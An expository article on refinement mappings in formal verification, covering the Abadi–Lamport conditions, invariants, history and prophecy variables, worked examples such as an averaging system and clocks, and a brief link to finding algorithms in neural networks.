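# Refinement mappings, history and prophecy variables, and when an abstraction map must exist

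## What is a refinement mapping, and what does it prove?

A refinement mapping is a function from the states of a detailed system to the states of a simpler one. Computer scientists use refinement mappings to prove that implementations are correct. If the function meets four conditions, the simpler system could have done anything an outside observer might see the detailed system do. The simpler system is usually the specification, which describes what the builder promised to deliver. The detailed system may be a program, a circuit, a network protocol, or a less abstract description of the same thing.

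The definitions below come from Abadi and Lamport's *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988). In a short review at the front of the report, Jim Saxe describes a client who orders a box containing circuit S and receives an epoxy brick with the right number of wires sticking out and some other circuit, I, sealed inside. The fabricator has met the order if the client cannot detect the substitution without breaking the brick open. Every behaviour of I must therefore produce the same signals on the wires as some behaviour of S.

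### States, behaviours and specifications

A rule pairing inputs with outputs is enough to specify a program that reads a number, prints its square root and stops. A queue or a clock keeps running, so its specification must cover the order of events. Abadi and Lamport therefore describe a system by its possible histories.

A state describes the whole system at one moment. It is a pair (e, y), where e is the visible part, which an observer can inspect, and y is the internal part. For a queue, e shows the items going in and coming out, and y is the list of items now waiting. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states that the specification allows; if the system stops, its final state repeats for ever. The specification constrains only the visible part of an implementation. It includes the list of waiting items because a queue is hard to describe without it, but an implementation may store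 the items in another form.

A state machine specifies behaviours with a set Σ of states, a set F of initial states, and a relation N that contains the pair ⟨s, t⟩ whenever the system may go from s to t in one step. It also permits a stuttering step, which changes nothing the specification describes, at any time. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2022) uses a clock as an example. A clock that displays hours and minutes should count as a clock that displays hours, but it takes 59 steps between changes of the hour in which only the minutes change. A specification that required a new hour at every step would exclude this clock. Two behaviours that differ only by finite amounts of stuttering therefore count as the same behaviour.

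A safety requirement forbids something bad, such as a queue returning items in the wrong order, and any violation occurs within finitely many steps. A liveness requirement demands that something good eventually happen, such as the completion of a pending removal from a non-empty queue, and no finite history can violate it. A state machine can always halt, because it may stutter for ever, so it can place only safety requirements on full states. To express other requirements, Abadi and Lamport add a supplementary condition L, a set of behaviours that is usually a liveness requirement. A specification is then a tuple (Σ, F, N, L), which allows exactly the behaviours in L that its state machine generates.

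A lower-level specification S₁ implements a higher-level specification S₂ if every visible behaviour of S₁ is also a visible behaviour of S₂. S₁ may therefore do less than S₂ permits. For example, if S₂ has no supplementary condition, a system that stays forever in a permitted initial state implements it. The definition also requires the two specifications to have the same visible states. If one displays an integer and the other a row of bits, someone must define which bits represent which integer before comparing them.

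### The four conditions

Suppose S₁ allows the behaviour (e₀, z₀), (e₁, z₁), (e₂, z₂), …, where the z's are its internal states. To show that S₂ allows the same visible behaviour, we must find internal states y₀, y₁, y₂, … such that S₂ allows (e₀, y₀), (e₁, y₁), (e₂, y₂), …. In general, the right yᵢ might depend on the entire infinite sequence, including later states. This is much easier when yᵢ depends only on the current pair (eᵢ, zᵢ), because a single function f from states of S₁ to states of S₂ then gives every (eᵢ, yᵢ).

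Let S₁ = (Σ₁, F₁, N₁, L₁) and S₂ = (Σ₂, F₂, N₂, L₂), and let Π(s) be the visible part of a state s. Abadi and Lamport define a refinement mapping as a function f from Σ₁ to Σ₂ that satisfies the following conditions.

- R1. The function keeps the visible part of every state: Π(f(s)) = Π(s).
- R2. It takes initial states to initial states: f(F₁) ⊆ F₂.
- R3. It takes each step to an allowed step or a stuttering step: if ⟨s, t⟩ ∈ N₁, then ⟨f(s), f(t)⟩ ∈ N₂ or f(s) = f(t).
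- R4. It takes every behaviour that S₁ allows to one that satisfies the supplementary condition of S₂: f(P₁) ⊆ L₂, where P₁ is the set of behaviours that S₁ allows.

Conditions R1 and R2 concern single states and R3 concerns pairs of states, so a person or a program can check them without considering whole behaviours. R4 concerns whole behaviours, but it is still easier to check than an arbitrary claim about infinite sequences because f acts on one state at a time. A common way to check R4 is to find a quantity that decreases with every step towards the required event and cannot decrease forever.

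These conditions imply that every visible behaviour of S₁ is a visible behaviour of S₂. To prove this, take any visible behaviour of S₁. By definition, S₁ allows some full behaviour s₀, s₁, s₂, … with that visible part, up to stuttering. Consider the sequence f(s₀), f(s₁), f(s₂), …. By R2, it begins in an initial state of S₂. By R3, every N₁ step becomes an N₂ step or a stuttering step, and stuttering steps remain stuttering steps because f gives equal values for equal states. The state machine of S₂ therefore generates the new sequence. By R4, the sequence also satisfies L₂, so S₂ allows it. By R1, it has the same visible part as the original sequence, so the visible behaviour we started with is also a visible behaviour of S₂.

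### Averages from a list, averages from two numbers

Lamport and Merz illustrate the method with a system that receives integers one at a time and, after each one, outputs the average of all the integers so far. It has two visible variables, *in* and *out*. While the system is ready for input, *in* has the special value rdy. The user enters an integer by setting *in* to that integer. The system then sets *out* to the average and *in* back to rdy.

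Specification A describes this with two internal variables, a count *num* and a total *sum*. Specification B uses only one, *seq*, which holds the whole sequence of inputs. The definitions follow those of Lamport and Merz. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, Sum and Len give the total and length of a sequence, and ⟨⟩ is the empty sequence.

| | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
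| Initial state | in = rdy, out = num = sum = 0 | in = rdy, out = 0, seq = ⟨⟩ |
| Input step | in = rdy; in′ is any integer; out, num and sum stay the same | in = rdy; in′ is any integer; seq′ is seq with in′ added at the end; out stays the same |
| Output step | in ≠ rdy; in′ = rdy; sum′ = sum + in; num′ = num + 1; out′ = sum′/num′ | in ≠ rdy; in′ = rdy; out′ = Sum(seq)/Len(seq); seq stays the same |

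To show that B implements A we need to compute *num* and *sum* from the state of B. The obvious attempt, Len(seq) and Sum(seq), fails. B lengthens its sequence as soon as an input arrives, whereas A updates its count and total only when it produces the output. With the obvious attempt, the arrival of the first input would change *num* from 0 to 1 during an input step, and A forbids that. The mapping has to leave out the newest element while an answer is pending. Let Front(seq) be the sequence without its last element. Then the mapping keeps *in* and *out* as they are and sets

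- num to Len(seq) if in = rdy, and to Len(Front(seq)) otherwise;
- sum to Sum(seq) if in = rdy, and to Sum(Front(seq)) otherwise.

On the inputs 3 and −2 it gives the following.

| in | out | seq in B | num from the mapping | sum from the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rdy | 0 | ⟨⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| rdy | 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| −2 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| rdy | 1/2 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2 | 1 |

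Without the *seq* column, the table is a behaviour of A. In the last step, for example, A requires the total to become 3 + (−2) = 1, the count 2 and the output 1/2, as in the bottom row.

We check the conditions in general because checking one run doesn't prove that they hold for the others. R1 holds because the mapping doesn't change *in* or *out*. R2 holds because an empty sequence has length 0 and total 0. For an input step, *num* is Len(seq) before the step and Len(Front(seq′)) after it. These are equal because removing the last element of seq′ gives seq, and *sum* is unchanged for the same reason. Output steps need more care, so we cover them in the next subsection. R4 holds trivially because A has no supplementary condition.

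R4 would matter if A also required that every input eventually receive an output. B could currently accept the 3 and then halt. The mapping would take this behaviour to one where A halts without producing an output for the 3, so R4 would fail, as it should, because B would no longer implement A. If B had the same requirement, R4 would follow immediately, because the requirement mentions only *in* and the mapping leaves *in* unchanged.

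B contains no counter or running total. The mapping shows that the count and the total can be computed from B's state and that they change as A specifies, but not that B ever computes them.

### Reachable states and invariants

Before an output step of B, the mapping gives *num* = Len(Front(seq)) and *sum* = Sum(Front(seq)). After the step, it gives *num* = Len(seq) and *sum* = Sum(seq). Specification A requires *num* to rise by exactly 1 and *sum* to rise by exactly *in*. Both hold if *seq* is not empty and its last element equals *in*, but the definition of an output step doesn't guarantee that *seq* meets these conditions.

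B has a state in which *in* is 5 and *seq* is ⟨3⟩. The definition permits an output step from this state to one in which *in* = rdy and *out* = 3. Under the mapping, this step takes the total from 0 to 3, but A requires it to go from 0 to 5, so R3 fails for this pair of states.

The failure does not matter, because B can never reach such a state. Only an input step can set *in* to 5, and that step also appends 5 to *seq*. A reachable state is one that occurs in some behaviour of the specification, and an implementation proof needs R3 only for steps between reachable states. Using this fact in a proof requires an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state. For B, this invariant is enough: *in* is an integer or rdy, *seq* is a finite sequence of integers, and whenever *in* is not rdy, *seq* is non-empty and its last element is *in*.

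The proof of an invariant is an induction. It holds in the initial state, where *in* is rdy and *seq* is empty. An input step preserves it by adding the new value of *in* to the end of *seq*. An output step preserves it by setting *in* to rdy, after which the last clause demands nothing. With the invariant in hand, the check of output steps goes through and the proof that B implements A is complete. (Lamport and Merz's printed invariant also requires *out* to be an integer. The value 1/2 in their own example refutes that clause, but the proof does not depend on it.)

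Abadi and Lamport choose a state set Σ₁ that contains only states satisfying the required invariant, so their four conditions do not mention invariants. Someone still has to find the invariant, and it often explains why a system works. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) proves that a two-process algorithm implements a lock. Each process raises a flag before it enters a stretch of code that only one may run at a time. When process 0 finds the other flag down and enters, the lock must be free under the mapping just beforehand. It is free because of the invariant that a process whose flag is down is outside that code.

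Lamport also shows that if a statement is invariant for the higher-level specification, substituting the mapping's expressions for its variables gives an invariant of the lower-level one. In A, whenever *num* is positive, *out* equals *sum* divided by *num*. The corresponding invariant of B is that, once there has been an output, *out* is the average of all the inputs, excluding an input that B has not yet answered.

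### Steps that disappear

Sometimes every step of B corresponds to a real step of A, but more often the lower-level system takes extra steps, which the mapping turns into stuttering steps that leave A's state unchanged. *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables* (Lamport, 2019) gives the example of a queue that an implementer has split in two. New items are added to the back queue, removals take from the front queue, and an internal step occasionally moves an item from the head of the back queue to the end of the front one. The mapping concatenates the two queues, front queue first. Moving an item between them doesn't change the combined list, so the internal step becomes a stuttering step of the ordinary queue.

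Lamport's 2025 book has a more extreme case. The higher-level program adds two numbers in one step and stops. The lower-level program adds them digit by digit from the right, as children learn to do, and deletes each pair of digits once it has used them. The mapping places the single high-level step at the very first digit. When the program has written k digits, the mapping gives as the finished result

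(number written so far) + 10ᵏ × (carry + what remains of the first number + what remains of the second).

For 321 + 23, the program first writes 4 and has 32 and 2 left, so the mapping gives 4 + 10 × (0 + 32 + 2) = 344. After the second digit it gives 44 + 100 × (0 + 3 + 0), again 344. The high-level program has its answer once the first digit is written, and every later step maps to a stuttering step. (The two programs share no visible variables, so R1 holds trivially.) The proof is sound, but the mapping performs whatever part of the addition the program has not yet done. None of the four conditions limits how much computation f may contain.

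### From data types to neural networks

Lamport and Merz trace refinement mappings back to Tony Hoare's abstraction functions. In *Proof of correctness of data representations*, Hoare (1972) considered data structures inside ordinary programs, such as an array that represents a set. An abstraction function maps each state of the array to the set it represents. An operation on the array is correct if performing it and then applying the abstraction function gives the same set as applying the function first and then performing the corresponding operation on sets. Hoare described the paper as a "belated understanding and formalisation" of other people's work.

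Methods for systems that run forever and do several things at once took another decade. Early proofs about these systems established particular properties, which left open whether a program failed some property that nobody had thought to list. Around 1980 researchers began looking for complete specifications instead. In a comment on Lamport (1983), *Specifying Concurrent Program Modules*, Lamport recalls watching colleagues spend days arguing over whether their list of properties was enough to specify a simple queue. That experience led him to use a state machine in place of the list in that paper. Lam and Shankar (1984), in *Protocol Verification via Projections*, worked on communication protocols that serve several functions at once. For each function they built a smaller "image protocol", which they called faithful if it preserved all the safety and liveness properties of the original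 that concerned that function. By the mid-1980s the method was well established, according to Lamport's later note on Abadi and Lamport. Researchers already knew that a correct implementation may have no refinement mapping until someone adds variables to it that record the past. They had not settled in general whether adding variables can always supply a mapping.

Whether a suitable mapping exists is also a question for neural networks. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple fixed function to them, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are called activations. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, so no programmer has chosen a method for the network to follow. Anyone with access to the network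 can print every activation, but it is hard to recognize a method in thousands of decimals. Researchers would like to find an algorithm in them. In a network that adds numbers, for example, they might look for a combination of activations that always equals the carry. To make such a claim exact, they need a function from activations to the algorithm's variables, much like the function from *seq* to *num* and *sum*. Causal abstraction is one framework that states what this function must satisfy. A network might give all the right answers and still have no such function to the algorithm a researcher has in mind. Or the permitted functions might be so flexible that one exists for almost any network, in which case finding it would reveal very little about how this network computes its answers.

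## Why can a correct implementation have no refinement mapping, and when does recording the past supply one?

A refinement mapping proves that an implementation is correct, but a correct implementation may not have one. The mapping can use only the current state of S₁, which may not hold enough information to determine a suitable internal state for S₂. Abadi and Lamport found that a mapping usually exists in practice, but they give three small examples in which S₁ is correct and no mapping exists.

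### One bit for a three-bit clock

Let S₂ be a clock with an internal counter c that starts at 0, counts up to 7 and then returns to 0. It displays only the last binary digit of c, which is 0 when c is even and 1 when c is odd. (Abadi and Lamport let S₂ display up to three digits, but one is enough here.) S₁ has no internal state, and its display alternates between 0 and 1, starting at 0. The two systems look the same to an observer, so S₁ implements S₂.

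Suppose f is a refinement mapping from S₁ to S₂. S₁ has only two states, 0 and 1, so f assigns only two counter values, a to state 0 and b to state 1. S₁ can pass through the states 0, 1, 0. The step from 0 to 1 changes the display, so it cannot map to a stuttering step, and R3 therefore requires b = a + 1 modulo 8. For the same reason, the step from 1 to 0 requires a = b + 1 modulo 8. Together these give a = a + 2 modulo 8, which is impossible. S₂'s counter has advanced by 2 when the display returns to 0, but f must give the same counter value both times.

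### Ten digits chosen in advance

In the next example, S₁ and S₂ each start with a blank display and add one digit per step until it shows ten. S₂ starts with a hidden list of ten digits, which can be any list, and displays them in order. S₁ has no hidden list and can choose any digit at each step.

S₁ implements S₂ because any sequence of digits S₁ produces could have been on S₂'s list from the start. If S₁ halts after three digits, S₂'s list only needs to begin with those three.

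Suppose again that f is a refinement mapping from S₁ to S₂. S₁ has one initial state, the blank display, and f must assign a particular list to it. Say the list begins with 4. S₁ may display a 7 first. This changes the display, so R3 requires S₂ to have a step that displays 7 from a blank display and a list that begins with 4, but S₂ has no such step. Any other list would fail in the same way, because S₁ can display any of ten digits first and the list agrees with only one of them.

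### A clock that ticks every ten seconds

In the last example, both systems are clocks that display hours and minutes and hide the seconds. S₂ advances by one second at each step and S₁ by ten. Both displays change from 12:00 to 12:01 to 12:02, and neither specification fixes how long a step takes, so each clock implements the other. It is easy to map the one-second clock to the ten-second clock by rounding the time down to a multiple of ten seconds, which turns nine steps out of ten into stuttering steps.

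There is no mapping in the other direction. Leaving the time unchanged fails because the step from 12:00:00 to 12:00:10 becomes a jump of ten seconds, which S₂ does not permit. Every other candidate f fails too. When S₁ steps from 12:00:50 to 12:01:00, the display changes, so f must map this step to a real step of S₂. The only step of S₂ that changes the display from 12:00 to 12:01 goes from 12:00:59 to 12:01:00, so f(12:01:00) = 12:01:00. By the same reasoning at the next change of the minute, f(12:01:50) = 12:01:59. But S₁ takes only five steps from 12:01:00 to 12:01:50, and each can advance S₂ by at most one second, so S₂ can get no further than 12:01:05.

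This failure depends on how R3 counts steps. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, let a refinement match one lower-level step with a sequence of higher-level steps. Under such a rule, the mapping that leaves the time as it is would work. Hesselink (2018), in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications*, argues from experience that a specification with more steps than its implementation need not be flawed, in response to the objection that it contains too much detail.

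### Adding a history variable

The alternating bit has no mapping because its state does not show how many times the display has changed. For the proof, we can add this number to S₁ as an auxiliary variable, which is an internal component that leaves the visible behaviours unchanged and does not have to be built into the actual system. An auxiliary variable that records what has happened so far is called a history variable.

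The new variable must only record the behaviour of S₁ and not interfere with it. Let S = (Σ, F, N, L) be the original specification and Sʰ = (Σʰ, Fʰ, Nʰ, Lʰ) the one with the history variable. A state of Sʰ is a pair (s, h), where s is a state of S and h is the record. The function erase(s, h) = s removes the record. Abadi and Lamport require the following conditions.

- H1. Every state of Sʰ is a state of S together with a record: Σʰ ⊆ Σ × H, for some set H of possible records.
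- H2. Erasing the record from the initial states of Sʰ gives exactly the initial states of S: erase(Fʰ) = F.
- H3. Every step of Sʰ is a step of S or a stuttering step once the record is erased: if ⟨(s, h), (s′, h′)⟩ ∈ Nʰ, then ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N or s = s′.
- H4. Whatever the record contains, Sʰ can take every step that S can take: if ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N and (s, h) ∈ Σʰ, then there is an h′ such that ⟨(s, h), (s′, h′)⟩ ∈ Nʰ.
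- H5. The supplementary condition ignores the record: a sequence of states is in Lʰ exactly when erasing the records gives a sequence in L.

These conditions imply that S and Sʰ have the same visible behaviours. First, Sʰ has no new ones, because erase is a refinement mapping from Sʰ to S. R1 holds because the record is internal, and R2, R3 and R4 follow from H2, H3 and H5.

Next we show that Sʰ loses no behaviour of S. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any behaviour that S allows. We build the records by induction. By H2, there is a record h₀ such that (s₀, h₀) is an initial state of Sʰ. Suppose we have records up to hᵢ. If the next step is a stuttering step, let hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ. Otherwise ⟨sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁⟩ is in N, and by H4 there is a record hᵢ₊₁ such that Sʰ can step from (sᵢ, hᵢ) to (sᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₁). We can always choose the next record without changing earlier ones, so the induction gives an infinite sequence (s₀,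 h₀), (s₁, h₁), (s₂, h₂), …. By H5 this sequence satisfies Lʰ, so Sʰ allows it.

A proof that S implements S₂ relies on the second half of the argument, because a refinement mapping from Sʰ to S₂ shows that S implements S₂ only if every visible behaviour of S is also one of Sʰ. Suppose a step counter added to S could not go above 4, so that Sʰ had to stop after four steps. A refinement mapping might then exist for Sʰ even if S did something S₂ forbids at its fifth step. H4 rules this counter out because S can take a fifth step and Sʰ cannot.

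In practice, nobody needs to check H4 separately for each new variable, because Lamport and Merz give a recipe that guarantees it. The recipe sets h's initial value from the initial state of S alone. For each kind of step, it adds an equation that sets h′ to an expression in the old value of h and the states before and after the step. Such an equation always has a solution, so it cannot prevent a step. When S stutters, h stays the same. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz 2017) gives the example of a step counter that starts at 0 and follows h′ = h + 1 whenever the variables of S change.

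### Repairing the clock

For the alternating bit, it is enough to count modulo 8. Let h start at 0 and add 1 to it, modulo 8, whenever the display changes. Let the states of S₁ʰ be the eight pairs (display, h) in which the display is 0 if h is even and 1 if h is odd. The sequence 0, 1, 0 now becomes

(0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2).

The two appearances of 0 are now different states, so a function can give them different counter values. The refinement mapping keeps the display and sets c = h. R1 holds because h and the display have the same parity, R2 because both counters start at 0, and R3 because both rise by 1 modulo 8 at each change. R4 holds trivially because S₂ has no supplementary condition. S₁ itself still has only one bit.

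### From a count and a total to a list

The averaging system of Lamport and Merz needs the same kind of repair. We showed that B, which keeps the whole sequence of inputs, implements A, which keeps only their count and total. The two specifications have the same visible behaviours, so A also implements B. But a refinement mapping that proved this would have to compute the sequence from the count and total.

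Two short runs show that this is impossible. The user enters 1 and then 3 in the first run, and 2 twice in the second. The states after the second output are as follows.

| Inputs | in | out | num | sum | seq required by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | rdy | 2 | 2 | 4 | ⟨1, 3⟩ |
| 2, 2 | rdy | 2 | 2 | 4 | ⟨2, 2⟩ |

A is in the same state at the end of both runs, so a function of A's state must give the same sequence for both. But in B, the visible inputs determine *seq*, because it starts empty and every input step appends that step's input.

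A mapping could return a made-up sequence with the right length and total, such as ⟨4, 0⟩. B would produce correct averages from it, but the mapping would still violate R3. If the next input were 5, the count would become 3 and the total 9, so the mapping would return ⟨9, 0, 0⟩, but B can only go from ⟨4, 0⟩ to ⟨4, 0, 5⟩. A refinement mapping has to reproduce how the higher-level state changes, even where a different state would lead to the same outputs.

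The remedy is to add a history variable h that records the inputs. It starts as the empty sequence, an input step appends the new input, and an output step leaves it unchanged. The mapping sets *seq* to h, so input steps of Aʰ immediately match input steps of B. Output steps require an invariant: *num* and *sum* have the values that the mapping from B to A would give them, with h in place of *seq*, and whenever *in* is not rdy, h is non-empty and its last element is *in*. At an output step, A sets the new total to *sum* + *in*. By the invariant, this is Sum(Front(h)) plus the last element of h, which is Sum(h). The new count is likewise Len(h), so A outputs Sum(h)/Len(h), as B requires.

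The same problem arises whenever an implementation keeps a summary and the specification keeps the data. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) describes a server that tells the user whether each new number is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. One specification of the server stores the set of all inputs, and the other stores only the minimum and maximum. The inputs 1, 9 and the inputs 1, 5, 9 leave the minimum and maximum the same, so no function of that state can recover the set. The history variable should therefore record the set.

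### From Lucas to Abadi and Lamport

The specification Aʰ contains the variables of A and a copy of B's variable, with an invariant connecting them. Peter Lucas used a construction of this kind in 1968 at IBM's laboratory in Vienna. Jones gives a first-hand account in *The Transition from VDL to VDM*. The Vienna laboratory and IBM's laboratory at Hursley, England, had described the programming language PL/I with different mechanisms for finding a procedure's local variables. To show that the mechanisms were equivalent, Lucas combined them into one larger machine that updated both sets of variables. He proved that every operation preserved an invariant linking the two sets, and argued that one could then erase the unnecessary "ghost variables".

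Jones used a refinement mapping, a function from the implementation's states to the abstract ones. The Vienna group understood that this was strictly less powerful than Lucas's method, but thought the restriction useful. If no function exists, the specification may be storing something it does not need, such as a list where a count would do. Jones called this "implementation bias". Much later, research with colleagues in Manchester showed him that some cases do require the more general method. Treating a missing function as a sign of bias is useful while someone is still writing a specification, and B could be replaced by A, but it helps less when they must prove that a system meets a specification already agreed with a client.

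Susan Owicki's 1975 doctoral thesis, which Abadi and Lamport cite for history variables, applied them to parallel programs. Jones (2010), in *The Role of Auxiliary Variables in the Formal Development of Concurrent Programs*, mentions one difficulty that arose there. Suppose that x starts at 0 and two processes each add 1 to it. The final value is 2, but this is hard to prove by reasoning about each process separately, because the value x = 1 does not show which process has acted. One solution is to add two variables, a and b, one for each process. Each starts at 0 and becomes 1 when its process adds to x. Then x = a + b throughout, and both are 1 at the end, so x = 2. But the reasoning about one process now involves a variable that records what the other has done. Jones warns that auxiliary variables can undermine compositionality, the ability to verify the parts of a system separately.

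Owicki and David Gries called these variables "auxiliary variables", according to Lynch and Vaandrager, who trace the basic idea back at least as far as Lucas. Abadi and Lamport later defined history variables without reference to any programming language. By then, as Hesselink recounts, researchers knew that recording the past is enough for any concurrent program that terminates, if the specification consists of a condition on the starting state and a condition on the final one. It is not always enough for the specifications in this section, which have internal states of their own and may run forever.

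### When the past is enough

Recording the past is enough if S₂'s visible history always determines its internal state. More precisely, suppose S₁ implements S₂, neither has a supplementary condition, and S₂ can be in only one state after any given finite visible history, ignoring stuttering. Let h record every state that S₁ has passed through, and let f(s, h) be the one state that S₂ can be in after displaying the same visible history as S₁. Such a state exists because S₁ might halt at this point, and S₂ must allow what S₁ has displayed. Lynch and Vaandrager call an automaton deterministic if it has the property analogous to S₂'s having only one possible state after each history.

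This f is a refinement mapping. R1 holds because the displays agree. R2 holds because, when h contains only an initial state, S₂ can only be in the initial state with that display. For R3, if a step of S₁ leaves the display unchanged, the visible history is the same up to stuttering, so f gives the same state as before. If the step changes the display, S₂ must be able to make the same change. It can only do so by going from the one state possible before the change to the one state possible after it, so S₂ permits this step. R4 holds trivially.

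The three-bit clock satisfies this condition because the number of display changes determines c, and specification B satisfies it because the user's inputs are visible. In both cases we recorded less than the whole run. Hesselink considers a full record overkill in actual proofs and recommends collecting only the relevant parts of the history.

The specification that chooses ten digits in advance does not satisfy the condition, because its hidden list could be any of ten billion while its display is blank. Failing the condition does not rule out a mapping, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the function that leaves every state unchanged is a refinement mapping from any specification to itself, however many internal states are possible.

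No history variable can help here. Let S₁ʰ be any specification obtained from S₁ by adding one, and suppose that f is a refinement mapping from S₁ʰ to S₂. By H2, S₁ʰ has an initial state (blank, h₀). The mapping must assign this state a list, and we may again suppose that the list begins with 4. S₁ can display a 7 first, so H4 implies that S₁ʰ can do so from (blank, h₀), whatever h₀ contains. But R3 would then require S₂ to display a 7 when its list begins with 4, which is impossible.

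A larger record would not change this, because at the start there is no past to record. Putting a guess in h₀ would not help either. H2 permits several initial records, so h₀ could contain a list of ten digits, but H4 would still let S₁ʰ display a digit that contradicted the list. A useful guess would have to rule out such steps, and a variable that does this is a prophecy variable. Abadi and Lamport first saw that history variables were not always enough in an example that Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing published in 1987.

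H4 also prevents a history variable from giving the ten-second clock a refinement mapping. S₁ʰ can still take each ten-second step in a single step, so it has a behaviour in which the minute changes every six steps. The earlier argument applies to that behaviour. The ten-second clock needs an auxiliary variable that adds stuttering steps.

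## What does a prophecy variable add, and why must its guesses be finite?

A prophecy variable is an auxiliary variable whose value is a guess about what the system will do. In the ten-digit example, S₁ chooses each digit when displaying it, while S₂ starts with a hidden list of all ten. No record of the past can supply that list, but we can give S₁ a prophecy variable p that lists the digits still to come. At the start, p may be any list of ten digits. The specification with p added, S₁ᵖ, can display only the first digit in p, and the step removes that digit from p.

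The refinement mapping sets S₂'s hidden list to the digits on the display followed by the digits in p. Each step moves one digit from the front of p to the end of the display, so the combined list never changes, and the new digit is always the one that S₂ would display next.

The proof also requires S₁ᵖ to have every visible behaviour of S₁. It does, because p can start as a list that begins with whatever digits S₁ displays.

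### A history variable with time reversed

Abadi and Lamport define prophecy variables by almost the same conditions as history variables, but with the direction of time reversed. The notation is also the same, except that Sᵖ replaces Sʰ and a guess p replaces the record h.

- P1. Every state of Sᵖ is a state of S together with a guess: Σᵖ ⊆ Σ × P, for some set P of possible guesses.
- P2′. A state of Sᵖ is initial exactly when erasing the guess gives an initial state of S.
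- P3. Every step of Sᵖ is a step of S or a stuttering step once the guess is erased.
- P4′. If ⟨s, s′⟩ ∈ N and (s′, p′) ∈ Σᵖ, then there is a p such that ⟨(s, p), (s′, p′)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ.
- P5. The supplementary condition ignores the guess.
- P6. For every state s of S, the number of guesses p with (s, p) ∈ Σᵖ is finite and at least one.

The primes on P2′ and P4′ distinguish them from P2 and P4, more general versions that let the variable add stuttering steps. P4′ is H4 with the direction of the steps reversed.

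| | Given | There must be |
|---|---|---|
| H4 | a step of S from s to s′, and a record h before it | a record h′ after it |
| P4′ | a step of S from s to s′, and a guess p′ after it | a guess p before it |

In the ten-digit example, suppose S₁ displays a 5 and the guess after the step is p′. The guess before the step must have been 5 followed by p′, so P4′ holds. H4 fails because S₁ can display a 7 at any point, but S₁ᵖ cannot do so when p begins with 5. P6 holds because, with k digits on the display, there are 10¹⁰⁻ᵏ possible lists of the remaining digits.

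P6 has no counterpart among the conditions for history variables. Abadi and Lamport attribute this to an asymmetry in time, since every behaviour has a first state but only a behaviour that stops has a last one.

### The counting machine

The main example is a machine that counts up from 0 and stops at some number from 0 to 9. The display shows the current number i, and an internal flag goes up when the machine has finished. While the flag is down, the machine may raise it or, if i is less than 9, add 1 to i.

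The prophecy variable j holds the number of counts left. While the flag is down, j can be any natural number for which i + j is at most 9. Once the flag is up, j is 0. The machine with j added can count only when j is positive, and each count reduces j by 1. It can raise the flag only when j is 0. For example, a run that starts with j = 3 must count three times before it can raise the flag.

| i | flag | j |
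|---|---|---|
| 0 | down | 3 |
| 1 | down | 2 |
| 2 | down | 1 |
| 3 | down | 0 |
| 3 | up | 0 |

The original machine chooses when to stop as it runs, whereas the initial value of j determines when the new one stops. To check P4′, suppose the machine has just counted from i − 1 to i and has j counts left. It must have had j + 1 left before the step, which is a permitted guess because (i − 1) + (j + 1) = i + j. If the machine has just raised the flag, j was 0 before the step and is still 0. H4 fails, for example, when i = 6 and j = 0, because the original machine could go on to 7.

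Both machines display the same sequences, which count from 0 to some n ≤ 9 and then repeat n forever. The new machine may also halt before j reaches 0, since a state machine can always halt, but the original machine can halt at the same number.

If we remove the limit, the original machine can count to any number, and j can start as any natural number. P1 to P5 still hold, and the check of P4′ is the same as before. But the original machine can now also count 0, 1, 2, 3, … without ever stopping. The machine with j cannot do this, because j must start at some number and the count stops at or before that number.

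This would make a false proof possible. Let S₂ be the same unlimited counter with the added condition that counting eventually stops. The original machine does not implement S₂. But every run of the machine with j stops, so the function that erases j is a refinement mapping from that machine to S₂. Someone who thought adding j was harmless would conclude that a counter with no limit always stops. As Abadi and Lamport put it, adding the variable has in effect added a liveness condition. Testing finite runs would never reveal this condition, because the machine with j can still count to any given number.

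P6 excludes j from the unlimited machine, since every state with the flag down now has infinitely many possible guesses.

### How finiteness saves the proof

We need to show that P1 to P6 guarantee that S and Sᵖ have the same visible behaviours. As with history variables, Sᵖ has no new ones because erase is a refinement mapping from Sᵖ to S. Showing that Sᵖ loses none is harder. With a history variable we could choose h₀, then h₁, and so on, because H4 always supplied the next record. P4′ supplies the previous guess instead, so we would have to work backwards from the end, and an infinite behaviour has no end.

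Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any behaviour of S, and let column i contain every guess p for which (sᵢ, p) is a state of Sᵖ. We draw an arrow from p in column i to p′ in column i + 1 if Sᵖ can step from (sᵢ, p) to (sᵢ₊₁, p′). If S stutters between sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁, we also draw an arrow from each guess in column i to the same guess in column i + 1.

By P6, no column is empty, so we can pick a guess in any column n. By P4′, there is an arrow to it from some guess in column n − 1, an arrow to that guess from one in column n − 2, and so on back to column 0. So for every n there is a path from column 0 to column n. But these paths might all be different, and we need a single infinite path.

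Column 0 contains only finitely many guesses. If the paths from each guess had a maximum length, the largest of these maximums would limit all paths from column 0, but we have just found paths of every length. So arbitrarily long paths start at one or more of these guesses. Call one of them p₀. The arrows from p₀ lead to finitely many guesses in column 1, so by the same argument, arbitrarily long paths also start at at least one of those, p₁. Continuing this way gives an infinite path p₀, p₁, p₂, …. This is König's lemma, a standard result about infinite graphs in which each point has finitely many successors.

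The sequence (s₀, p₀), (s₁, p₁), (s₂, p₂), … is the behaviour we wanted. Its first state is initial by P2′, whatever the guess p₀ is, and the sequence satisfies the supplementary condition by P5.

For the unlimited counter, column 0 contains every natural number. The guess n begins a path that ends at column n. Each path is therefore finite, but there are paths of every length, because with infinitely many guesses there need not be a longest path.

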